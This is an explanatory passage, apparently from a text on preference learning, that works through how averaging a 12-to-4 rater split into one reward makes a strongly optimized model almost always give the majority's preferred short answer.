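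The remaining 16 raters then judge ten similar pairs, and the developer averages each person's choices to reduce the effect of occasional mistakes. One of the three who chose the detailed bread answer usually prefers short answers, and two of the 13 who chose the short one usually prefer detail, so the count is now 12 to 4 in favor of short answers.

The 12 raters who prefer the short answer and the four who prefer the detailed one are consistent, so asking more people would measure the split more precisely but not remove it. A single reward fitted to their votes would score the short answer ln(12/4) = 1.10 higher, and at an optimization strength of 10, the model would give the short answer more than 99.99% of the time. A model that represents both preferences could give short answers by default and detailed ones to users who seem to want them. If the product can give everyone only one fixed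 answer, the developer will choose the short one, as the original majority vote would have.
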